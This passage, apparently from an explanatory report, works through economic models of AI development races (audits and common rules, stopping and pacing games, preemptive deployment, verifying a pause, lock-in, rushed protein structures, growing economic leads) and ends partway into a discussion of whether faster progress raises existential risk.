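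The accord doesn't restrict how much research a company does, so in Gan's model each company has as much reason to hurry as before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies spend more on safety. If every company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. The companies would offset some of the added safety by racing harder, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The takeoff period would shrink from 18 to about 16 months, so AI would arrive sooner. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

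The accord doesn't require a 25 percent safety share or any other, but it commits companies to fixing the problems that auditors find. A company that stopped training until it had fixed them would slow down. The model leaves out this possibility, so its prediction that the accord won't slow the race holds only if the fixes take little time.

### Inputs that look like results

The figures of 18 months and 75 percent for the race are assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered both "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them, so they are not evidence that competition creates a 75 percent risk.

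Gan also assumes the research share of 50 percent, then chooses the strength of the contest so that three companies will settle on it. At that speed, a month is worth 8.3 percent. Waiting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percent, and the contest must account for the rest. The calculation shows how large the reward for speed must be if companies behave as the model assumes, but it doesn't measure that reward in any real market.

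One company's accounts for 2026 give a partial check on the assumed 50 percent share for capability research. Gan reports that at least 73 percent of the company's spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. That includes safety research and internal use, so the share for capability research could be well below 73 percent. The risk in the race rises to 79 percent if the true share is 75 percent, and falls to 66 percent if it is 25 percent. The common rule's 69 months and 6 percent risk don't depend on the strength of the contest, so they stay the same.

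The productivity of safety research matters more, but Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured it. Gan derives the figure of 0.086 a month from another number in the AI Futures Project's example, a risk of about 40 percent if outside assessors limited the danger each company could create. Gan treats this risk as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, which the AI Futures Project did not claim, and calculates how fast safety knowledge would have to grow for the pause to have that result.

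The 40 percent is disputed. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors under commercial pressure would probably approve some dangerous models. This objection concerns the assessors rather than safety research, but it makes 40 percent a poor basis for estimating what a month of research achieves.

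If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure. V would then be negative at every speed, and even companies under a common rule would go as fast as they could. The case for slowing down depends on earlier arrival adding more hazard through lost safety knowledge than it removes through shorter exposure. In the baseline, arriving a month sooner at full speed adds 10.8 percent to the cumulative hazard through lost knowledge and removes about 2.6 percent through shorter exposure.

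### How to vary the inputs

The table shows how the results change with different assumptions. In the second row, Gan refits the model so that companies still choose a research share of 50 percent. In the other rows, the strength of the contest keeps its original value unless stated otherwise. Several of the dates again follow from the formula for T.

| Assumption | Race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
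| Baseline | 18 months, 75% | 69 months, 6% |
| Risk of 25% at full speed | 18 months, 25% | 48 months, 4% |
| Safety research 25% more productive | 17 months, 66% | 58 months, 5% |
| Safety research 25% less productive | 15 months, 89% | Over 80 months, 7% |
| Contest half as strong | 29 months, 49% | 69 months, 6% |
| Takeoff of 9 months at full speed | 7 months, 77% | 63 months, 10% |
| Takeoff of 36 months at full speed | 39 months, 66% | 84 months, 4% |

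The common rule is slower and safer in every row, but by varying amounts. An assessor should first vary the risk at full speed and the productivity of safety research, since these also determine whether delay is worthwhile. Varying them together is a better test than varying them one at a time, because someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous may also doubt that safety research achieves much.

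Each change also requires deciding whether to refit the contest. Refitting helps explain why companies put half of their computing power into research, if one accepts that they do, while keeping the contest fixed helps predict how the same companies would behave if the technology were different. With a takeoff period of 9 months, only keeping the contest fixed works, because exposure matters so much that no contest would make companies settle on 50 percent. Each would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible.

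A research share of 95 percent is the highest possible when safety takes 5 percent, so companies that reach it would go faster if they could. The results for four companies, for less productive safety research and for the 9-month takeoff all reach this limit. Stronger competition would leave these results unchanged, which could give the false impression that competition no longer matters.

Two other assumptions, both shared with the earlier example of one to six firms, are worth checking before applying the 69 months to a real policy. The first is that the common rule counts only the companies' own profits and losses, not the rest of society's. The second is that safety depends on the share of computing power spent on it, not the amount. If more chips did produce more safety knowledge, the companies could reach the same level of protection in less time.

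## Modelling how rivalry decides how far development goes

In Gan's model of the race, every path that avoided catastrophe ended at the same technology, and rivalry changed only when it arrived and how dangerous the path was. Competing firms may also build systems they would never have built without a rival, which would change the outcome even if every earlier step happens on the same date.

### Choosing only when to stop

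*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) isolates this effect by fixing the speed of development. Two firms advance at the same constant speed, and each chooses only when to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The only risk is transition risk, meaning that a disaster may end both firms' profits while either is pushing the frontier forward. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

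A firm that continues for a moment raises all its future profits by a small proportion but puts all of them at risk. If its rival's technology stays where it is, the firm should stop when

∂ ln π/∂x ≤ λ(x)

where π is its profit, x is its own technology and λ is the hazard rate. If another year of progress would raise profits by 6 percent and the hazard rate is 4 percent a year, the firm continues. The discount rate drops out because it applies equally to what the firm might gain and what it might lose.

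One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how rivalry adds to a firm's gain from advancing. The numbers here are invented. Each year of progress makes the market 4 percent more valuable to a firm. When the firms are level, a firm that advances alone also takes customers from its rival, which adds another 4 percent. The hazard rate after t years is 0.01e^(0.2t), so it starts at 1 percent a year and reaches 4 percent after 6.9 years.

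If the firms could agree to stop together, they would stop at that point, because neither gains customers when both advance. Without an agreement, each firm takes into account the customers it might win, so it continues while the hazard rate is below 8 percent.

| | Years of progress | Hazard rate at the end | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed joint stop | 6.9 | 4.0% | 14% |
| Race, lower bound | 9.4 | 6.6% | 24% |
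| Race, upper bound | 10.4 | 8.0% | 30% |

Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier ends up between these two bounds in every equilibrium, provided that each firm sees at once when the other stops. At the upper bound, a firm that stops knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival will have nobody left to race. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never made any progress. A firm in that position has fewer customers left to win, so it stops sooner.

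Rivalry does not make technology arrive sooner in this example. In every row, the world reaches the technology of year five in year five. An assessor who compared only dates would conclude that competition had no effect, although it has doubled the chance of disaster. Competition also has a benefit, since the worlds that survive the race have permanently better technology. An estimate of "years gained" for a level that the baseline never reaches suggests that the assessor has confused a change in outcome with earlier arrival.

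The test depends on proportional gains, so it can give surprising results. Fudenberg and Koh apply it to firms that use better technology to cut production costs, and find that these firms stop development earlier when the market is larger. Their margins are already high, so a further cost reduction adds proportionally less to the profits they could lose.

### Slow news and low trust

When one firm stops, its rival may not notice for some time. Until it does, the rival keeps gaining customers and the danger continues, so stopping first puts a firm at a disadvantage. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

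How long is long enough depends on four rates. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the hazard rate λ is constant and higher than α. Both firms would then rather stop at once, as long as the other does too. Endless racing is an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where r is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with α = 0.5, β = 0.25, λ = 1 and r = 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, the delay has to exceed 15 years. With a much milder hazard rate of 12 percent, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, it has to exceed seven. Slow news alone therefore seems unlikely to keep AI companies racing forever. With shorter delays the firms do stop, but each would like the other to go first, so they may overshoot the upper bound before one gives in.

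Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each rival might be a type that never stops. A company whose leaders don't believe in the danger could be one. The table applies the paper's formulas to its own example, again treating one unit of time as a year, and shows how likely it must be that a rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Needed for any stopping | Needed to rule out a certain endless race |
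|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2.5 years | 8.0% | 20.6% |
| 1 year | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| None | 4.7% | 4.7% |

Below the first figure, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between the two figures, firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect. The required trust is low because racing is so dangerous in this example that it is worth little.

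Learning sooner that a rival has stopped has two opposite effects. A firm that stops first loses less, because a willing rival follows sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing on until it sees its rival stop, which undermines a plan to stop together. Cutting the delay from four years to one therefore raises the trust needed for any firm to stop, and only a further cut lowers it again. Better monitoring may not help firms that barely trust each other unless it is very fast.

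### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Stopping for good is an extreme choice, and firms have milder options in the September 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. The level of development that safety research has made safe rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed, and the danger lasts until that level catches up with the frontier. The choice between the two models depends first on whether the danger would end when development stops.

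Suppose two firms are level with each other and with safety. They can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Pacing carries no risk. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ whenever the frontier is above the safe level, each unit of current yearly profit leads to a total value of

Racing: 1/[r + λ − (α − β)]

Pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

A firm is worth more if both firms pace than if both race when the hazard rate λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β). With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, profits grow by 4 percent a year if both race and by 2 percent if both pace. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, so it is worth the danger only if the hazard rate is below 2 percent a year. At a hazard rate of 3 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, a firm that earns $1 billion a year is worth $33.3 billion if both pace and $25 billion if both race.

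In this model, rivalry brings the technology sooner and also changes the outcome. A full-speed race makes in ten years the progress that would take twenty at the slower pace, with a 26 percent chance of disaster during those ten years.

The 2 percent cutoff applies when both firms make the same choice, but each firm controls only its own speed. If its rival keeps racing, a firm that is level with the rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival will still push the frontier forward. A firm that is slightly ahead can remove the danger for a while by waiting at the safe level until the rival catches up. But it then gives up half of the growth from its own progress, while the rival's progress reduces its profits either way. Waiting is worthwhile only if λ > (1 − g)α, which is a cutoff of 5 percent when α = 0.10.

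| Hazard rate | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

At 3 percent, both firms prefer pacing, yet each will race if it expects the other to race. The joint cutoff shows when an agreement would benefit both firms, but it does not predict that they will reach one. People who say that companies will slow down once the danger outweighs the profits mistake the joint cutoff for a prediction and ignore what each company expects its rivals to do.

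In the middle range, a common rule like Gan's could work mainly by changing expectations, since no firm wants to break it while the others keep to it. Below 2 percent, each firm would want to break it, so the rule would need enforcement. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 1 and 2.5 percent if safety advances at three-quarters of full speed.

Starting late can also make pacing impossible. With a hazard rate of 3 percent, two evenly matched firms will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than 3.2 years of full-speed progress above the safe level. At that limit, the wait takes 6.4 years, with no growth and the danger still present. If they are further above the safe level, both prefer to keep racing, even though they would have chosen to pace had they started earlier.

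A firm has another reason to break away if it can hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a system, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. In the same example, firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to 11.8 years at a hazard rate of 3 percent, 2.2 years at 2.2 percent, and about seven months at 2.05 percent. Evaluators inside companies, which Amodei has proposed, would shorten the lag. In this example, they determine whether firms can sustain pacing only when the hazard rate is barely above the cutoff, and nobody knows whether real companies face such a rate.

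### Deploying at an expected loss

The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* comes from treating deployment as an option, which a firm can use now or keep for later. Two rivals have a system that is safe with probability p. Deploying it costs I, and the first to deploy gets its value V if it is safe. If it is unsafe, both suffer a loss of D. The payoffs are:

First to deploy: pV − (1 − p)D − I

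Second: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a firm compares going first with going second. The firm deploys once V exceeds I/p, however large D is.

With invented values of 90 percent for p, $90 billion for I and $5 trillion for D, a firm that fears being second deploys once a safe system is worth $100 billion. A firm with no rival would wait until it was worth $656 billion, and a planner who counted both firms' losses would wait until $1,211 billion. At a value of $400 billion, the firm that goes first expects to lose $230 billion, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose $500 billion if its rival goes first. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the threshold for a firm with no rival from $656 billion to $1,211 billion but leaves the threshold for a firm that fears being second at $100 billion, so firms deploy at an expected loss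 over a wider range of values.

This result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the firm does not. Suppose instead that the rival might also wait, and that both get nothing if neither deploys. At a value of $400 billion, the firm then prefers to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 54 percent likely to wait. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, that threshold falls to 27 percent. A larger disaster therefore does deter firms when restraint might prevent it.

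Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find such deterrence in a model of two states that either race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause to maximise safety. A state that pauses may still win, and its system is then safe. If losing control would be bad enough compared with the advantage of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's September model. When the states are almost level and value supremacy more than they fear catastrophe, both race. This result also depends on what restraint achieves, so an assessor should establish that before asking how bad the catastrophe would be.

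In the option model, a firm's confidence in its own safety work makes the race worse. If a firm believes that its system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 88 percent, going first seems to prevent $100 billion of expected losses, which is more than the $90 billion cost. The firm would therefore deploy even if the system earned nothing. Two firms can each believe that their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

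Liability would separate the two payoffs, because only the firm that deploys would pay. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a penalty of 2D for an unsafe system makes the firm wait as long as the planner would. In the example, 2D is $10 trillion, which no company could post as collateral. A penalty of $500 billion would raise the $100 billion threshold only to $156 billion.

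In the formula, a firm pays this penalty only if its system is unsafe. The paper's text proposes a stricter rule, under which a firm would forfeit its collateral for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Because every uncertified deployment would incur this penalty, it could be much smaller than one that applies in one case out of ten. It would still need to be an enormous $1 trillion to match the planner's threshold for uncertified systems, and it would work only if the certificate were reliable.

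The paper's other remedy is to share the prize. If the second firm received 46 percent of the value of a safe system, the first would wait as long as the planner would, even without a penalty.

### Testing the assumptions

All of these models leave out something that could change the stopping point. The table varies one assumption at a time in the first example, where firms stopped after at most 10.4 years of progress.

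| Assumption | Latest stop | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10.4 years | 30% |
| Both firms think the hazard rate is half its true value | 13.9 years | 53% |
| A firm that stops loses 4% of its profits each year | 12.4 years | 42% |

In the second row, firms apply the right test but get the hazard rate wrong. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know this rate, but real developers have to estimate it and disagree widely. In the third row, profits no longer last after a firm stops development. With open-weight models only months behind, a company that stopped improving its product would probably lose customers. Each percentage point of profit lost per year adds one percentage point to the gain from continuing.

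The danger may also persist after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard rate stays at the level it has reached, firms respond only to further increases in it. With a discount rate of 5 percent, firms in the example would stop after 6.0 years. Adding a constant 2 percentage points to the hazard rate would make them continue until 7.7 years, because they would have less future profit to protect. In the original version, where stopping ends the danger, the same addition makes them stop earlier, after 9.0 years instead of 10.4.

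The upper bound holds for more than two firms if they all see each other stop, but it is harder for them all to trust each other. If each of five rivals is 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all five are willing is 59 percent.

The first model also treats a stop as permanent. If firms can restart, the upper bound no longer applies. The threat of resuming the race could lead firms to continue for longer or to stop earlier.

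The possibility of a secret restart also makes a pause harder to verify over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower is six months behind when the pause starts, and would then need 12 months of secret work to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have many more chips. The leader would have less time to respond, so it would need more monitoring to deter cheating.

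In Gan's example, that monitoring is worth its cost to both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries use the pause for verified safety research, they gain more from keeping the agreement, and it can last 25.5 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact number of months. A pause that both sides can verify today may not remain verifiable for the five years that the AI Futures Project proposes, unless monitoring improves or the agreement also limits the growth of computing power.

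## Testing whether rivalry changes the kind, quality or control of a technology

Even without a catastrophe, rivalry can have lasting effects on which design everyone uses, how well it works or who controls it. To distinguish these effects from acceleration, an assessor needs to check whether the difference would persist once slower development, with less rivalry, had reached the same stage, and what it would take to reverse that difference.

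### Waiting for the slower path

Suppose a company launches a new kind of AI system in 2036 with 90 percent of the market. As competitors copy the system, its share falls towards 30 percent, with the remaining gap halving every two years. Then suppose rivalry brings the launch forward to 2034. The table shows the company's share in the 2036 baseline and in two versions of the race. In the first, competitors catch up as they would have anyway. In the second, some customers become too dependent to leave, so the share falls only towards 60 percent. All the numbers are invented.

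| Year | Baseline | Race, acceleration only | Race with lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2034 | Not launched | 90% | 90% |
| 2036 | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 2038 | 60% | 45% | 68% |
| 2040 | 45% | 38% | 64% |
| 2044 | 34% | 32% | 61% |

In 2036 the company's share is 30 points lower in the accelerated race than in the baseline, but only because it has faced competitors for two years longer. The gap halves every two years, and by 2044 it is two points. Someone whose study ended in 2036 might wrongly conclude that rivalry had made the market more competitive. They would also get the direction of the effect wrong in the race with lock-in, where the company seems weaker than in the baseline in 2036 but is much stronger from 2038 onwards.

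One way to avoid this mistake is to compare the paths the same number of years after launch. Two years after launch, the company has 60 percent of the market in both the baseline and the accelerated race, and 75 percent in the race with lock-in. This comparison works only if market share depends on the time since launch. If a competition law takes effect in 2038, for example, the company will be four years past launch on one path and two years past launch on the other. Comparing the paths on the same date, some years after the slower one has caught up, is therefore also useful.

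The wait should cover the acceleration plus the time temporary differences take to fade. In the example, the baseline launch comes two years after the early one, and the 30-point gap takes about five more years to shrink below five points. The waiting time should depend on the outcome being assessed, since followers may match a leader's capability within months but customers may take years to change suppliers.

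A difference can persist because reversing it would cost too much, or because nobody who could reverse it would gain from doing so. In the second case, a subsidy or a new rule may be enough to reverse it. The cost of reversal may rise over time, so an assessor should estimate it for several dates.

### How early customers can decide which design wins

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models people who choose one after another between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. EH.Net's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it.

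Suppose half of all customers prefer design A, half prefer design B, and they arrive in random order. Each customer values the preferred design 5 points more than the other, and each existing user makes a design worth 2 points more. When the designs have equal numbers of users, customers choose the one they prefer. But once A is three users ahead, its lead is worth 6 points, so even customers who prefer B choose A. From then on, every customer adds to A's lead. On average, one of the designs gains a three-user lead after nine customers.

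If A launches early and wins the first two customers, its chance of taking the whole market rises from 50 to 83 percent. If customers gained nothing from other users, the same head start would leave A with about 501 of the first 1,000 customers. A race to launch first can therefore have a permanent effect or almost none, depending on how much users benefit from each other.

When A is three users ahead, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 point would persuade the next customer who prefers B to choose B, but the subsidy would have to exceed 195 points if A were 100 users ahead. Arthur concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change a locked-in path, and that the winning technology is not necessarily the most efficient one. Expectations can worsen the problem, because customers who expect A to win may choose it before it has much of a lead.

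### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented an alternative in 1936, and its supporters claimed that typists could learn it quickly and then type much faster. IIASA, the research institute that published Arthur's first paper on the subject, still presents QWERTY as an inefficient layout that won anyway.

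Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the wartime US Navy tests favouring Dvorak's layout were badly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. They gave more weight to a 1956 government study, in which typists retrained on Dvorak did no better than typists given extra training on QWERTY. If they are right, people kept QWERTY because switching had little benefit.

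Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted, so it passes the first half of the persistence test, but they disagree about whether it did any harm. Its persistence doesn't prove harm, because people also keep using a standard that is good enough. To show harmful lock-in, an assessor needs evidence that the benefit to users of all switching together would exceed the cost of switching. The history of QWERTY is weak evidence for this.

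### Which problems rivals choose

Competition can also affect which technologies researchers try to develop. Suppose two companies each have one research team and a choice of two projects. Each project is worth $10 billion to the first company that succeeds at it. A team has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at the easier project and a 40 percent chance at the harder one.

If the two companies take different projects, their combined expected gain is $10 billion, of which the company with the harder project expects $4 billion. That company would do better by switching to the easier project, because two teams working on it have an 84 percent chance that at least one succeeds, which gives each company an expected $4.2 billion. Both therefore choose the easier project, and their combined expected gain falls to $8.4 billion, whereas a single owner of both teams would have assigned them to different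 projects.

Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The Direction of Innovation*, find that competing firms race towards easy projects in this way and neglect projects that mainly help others. If success on the harder project allowed someone else to make a further invention worth $5 billion, splitting the teams would be worth $12 billion to society, but the two companies would make the same choice as before. Bryan and Lemus show that a policy to correct the direction of research must account for inventions that nobody makes, which ordinary patents and prizes do not do. An assessor has a similar difficulty, because a list of released AI systems leaves out the ones that developers neglected.

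Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, find that competition puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems, so researchers solve those problems too soon compared with the rest. This may change only the order in which inventions arrive. If both teams in the example move on to the harder project after finishing the easier one, society eventually gets both inventions. An assessor who looked only at the first few years would see a change of direction that later disappears.

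### When early research attracts later research

The change of direction can last if success in one field attracts more researchers to it. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2012) models this with researchers who choose between clean and dirty technologies. In the model, new discoveries build on earlier ones in the same field, so a field that is ahead tends to stay ahead.

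The same logic could apply to two AI designs. Suppose design B scores 100 on performance, while design A, which is easier to inspect, scores 60. Whichever design researchers work on improves by 20 percent a year, and the other does not improve. Without intervention, they work on B because it performs better. If a government pays them to work on A for three years, A reaches about 104 and they continue with it when the payments end. If the payments end after two years, A has reached only about 86 and they return to B.

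Suppose instead that the government waits five years before it starts. By then B has reached 249, and the payments must last eight years. A race that brings forward five years of progress on B has the same effect as this delay. Temporary support is enough only when one technology can easily replace the other. If it can't, Acemoglu and colleagues find that the support may have to be permanent.

Otherwise identical economies can also settle at either a high or a low level of investment. *AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) models an economy in which companies gain from AI only if they invest more than a minimum amount and have well-trained workers, while workers train more if they expect companies to invest. With one set of invented values, workers spend 28 percent of the first half of their lives training if they expect investment and 16 percent if they don't. Investment is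 profitable only in the first case, so either expectation proves correct. Technology improves by 32 percent in each generation when investment is high and not at all when it is low.

This model does not include competition between AI developers. But a burst of competitive spending could convince workers that companies will keep investing, and so move an economy to the high path. If investment and training fall back to their old levels when the rivalry weakens, the rivalry has only accelerated growth for a while.

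### Racing and quality in structural biology

Some of the most detailed evidence that racing lowers quality comes from structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes that records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted the finished structure. The archive also calculates or checks how detailed each structure is and how well it fits the data, so scientists cannot exaggerate its quality. The main analysis covers 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

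Hill and Stein count a race when a second team had already submitted a structure of the same or a very similar protein by the time the first team's structure became public. About 8 percent of the structures from ordinary university and company laboratories were in such a race. Because scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, Hill and Stein also compare proteins by their potential, which is the number of citations predictable from facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Proteins near the top of this scale are about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom.

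Ordinary laboratories finish these high-potential structures sooner, but the quality is lower. The quality could be lower because important proteins are harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein use structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and they publish papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for ordinary laboratories. If difficulty fully explained the drop in quality, the groups' structures should show just as large a drop for important proteins as those from ordinary laboratories.

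| High-potential compared with low-potential proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from data to submission | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The last column is the estimated effect of competition, which comes from comparing how each group's work changes with the importance of the protein. Structural genomics groups finish more than a year sooner on average, mainly because they rarely write papers, so comparing the groups' averages instead would make it look as if scientists work faster when they don't race.

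The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty of important proteins affects both groups equally. Hill and Stein find that controlling for protein size barely changes the results. They also consider their estimate of lost quality conservative, because structural genomics groups may compete a little too. In a separate experiment, they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and to do slightly fewer quality checks. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour, but random assignment means that harder projects cannot explain the difference.

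### Whether later work repaired the defects

A poor structure can still show what a protein does, but drug design usually requires a better one. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories are not detailed enough to meet a common standard for drug design. The lost quality would therefore matter a good deal if it were permanent.

Hill and Stein checked whether anyone later submitted a better structure of the same protein. These later structures closed about 75 percent of the quality gap, which would reduce it from 0.39 standard deviations to about 0.1. Looking only at the first structures would make a mostly temporary loss seem permanent. The data end in 2018, so scientists may have improved more of the recent structures since then.

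Improving a structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

In their example, a careful scientist produces a good structure in a year. A scientist who rushes produces a poorer one in six months, and someone else then needs a year to bring it up to the same standard. If that work starts only after the rushed structure is finished, the race produces a first structure six months sooner but a good one six months later. An estimate of acceleration should therefore state what quality the technology has to reach.

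An assessor could study AI products in a similar way, by comparing those that faced a close rival with those that didn't, at developers with strong and weak reasons to race, and then following each product through its later updates. But there are far fewer major AI models than protein structures, and developers who don't race may build on the work of those who do. The 75 percent figure is also no guide to AI, because some software faults take only minutes to fix, while others may do harm that no update can undo.

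### When a lead in AI keeps growing

A follower may eventually match the quality of a leader's technology but remain behind in wealth and power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, models two economies with AI that can do any work humans can. The leader may be ahead in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses that technology, and the hardware it has to run it. Better technology encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the technology, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But copying and competing investment help the follower catch up.

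Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial advantages have ended. If x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, they change at the rates

dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λₓ or λ_z means a gap tends to close by itself. β measures how much the technology improves with wider use, and ρ measures how much use increases as the technology improves. The economies converge if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ, which means the forces that close the gaps are stronger than the feedback between them.

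For example, suppose the gaps in quality and use would each close at 20 percent a year on their own. They close at 10 percent a year if β and ρ are both 0.1, but grow at 10 percent a year if both are 0.3. The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's if both gaps start at the same size and capital moves quickly to where it is most productive.

| Years | Weak feedback (0.1) | Strong feedback (0.3) |
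|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 19.2 |

After one year, an assessor could easily miss the difference between a temporary lead and one that will keep growing, and even twenty years may not be enough. In Sytsma's simulations where the gap grows but stays below a hundredfold for twenty years, the leader's income is on average only about 30 percent higher at the end of that period. A short study can therefore miss a real change in outcome as well as report a false one.

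A shortage of hardware slows this process but may not stop it. Even when the leader can use only as much AI as its hardware allows, the gap grows if income buys enough new hardware and using that hardware improves the technology enough. In the example with strong feedback, suppose the hardware gap would also close at 20 percent a year by itself, but each unit of the income gap adds 0.1 a year to the hardware gap. The gaps then grow at about 3 percent a year instead of 10 percent.

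### The assumption that matters most

If λₓ is positive, a lead in technology helps the leader improve faster than the follower can copy, and the gap grows regardless of the other values. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn randomly from wide ranges. The gap grew in about 79 percent of them, and in 51 percent the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the values should be positive. Roughly 78 percent of the simulations with a positive value reach the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Someone who thinks a positive λₓ is unlikely should expect far fewer extreme outcomes than the simulations produced.

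The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on a judgement. Sytsma assumes that AI will make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains exclusive to the leader. Nobody has measured the share that remains exclusive. Today's followers lag only briefly, which suggests that they copy quickly, but this is evidence about capability rather than income. Sytsma notes in a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that more efficient methods can close a gap in capability without closing one in infrastructure.

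The gap grows without limit only because the equations are linear. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, the gap would become very large but eventually stop growing. The model also leaves out alliances and loss of control over AI. Both economies compete in every simulation, so the results cannot show how much rivalry adds, but they can help an assessor judge whether a lead gained through rivalry would last.

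Sytsma also tests what might reverse a lead. Once the leader's income is five times the follower's, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevents a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases with a negative λₓ but only 12 percent of cases with a positive λₓ. If the follower acts earlier, the policy succeeds in about 25 percent of cases with a positive λₓ.

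Waiting longer therefore makes the result of the persistence test clearer but can reduce the chance of reversing the change. An assessor who has to advise before the slower path has caught up can still measure the forces behind the gap, such as how quickly followers copy, how much products improve with use and how much of its income the leader spends on new hardware.

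## Checking whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Competition that changes only when a technology arrives can still change the outcome, because timing affects how long people live with one danger and how well prepared they are for the next. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually makes humanity more likely to survive, while supporters of an AI slowdown usually assume the opposite. They disagree largely because they assume different things about what produces safety.

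### Less time at each dangerous level

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) studies existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. In its simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. For example, at one level many people might be able to engineer a deadly virus, and at a higher level vaccines might arrive in time to stop it.

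Suppose humanity has to pass through levels of technology with a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, and that this takes 100 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, so the chance of survival is about 61 percent. At twice the pace, humanity passes through the same levels in 50 years, and the chance of survival is 78 percent. In general, the cumulative hazard is

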